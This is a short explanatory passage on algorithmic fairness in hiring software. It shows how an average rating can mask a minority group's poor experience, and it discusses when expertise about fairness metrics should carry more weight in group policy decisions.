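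An average can hide differences between groups. Suppose 900 applicants give a firm's software 4.5 out of 5 for fairness, while 100 applicants from an ethnic minority give it 2. The average is 4.25, which looks excellent. The firm should report the groups separately and then check the software's decisions, because the 100 applicants may have noticed something that the other 900 had no reason to look for.

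Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving more weight to people who understand the metrics when a group decides on a fairness policy. This is reasonable when the group is choosing between equal selection rates and equal error rates, since someone who confuses the two may vote for the opposite of what she wants. It would be a mistake when the group is deciding about voice, appeals and respect, because the accountant doesn't need to understand error rates to know that nobody at her firm would hear her appeal.
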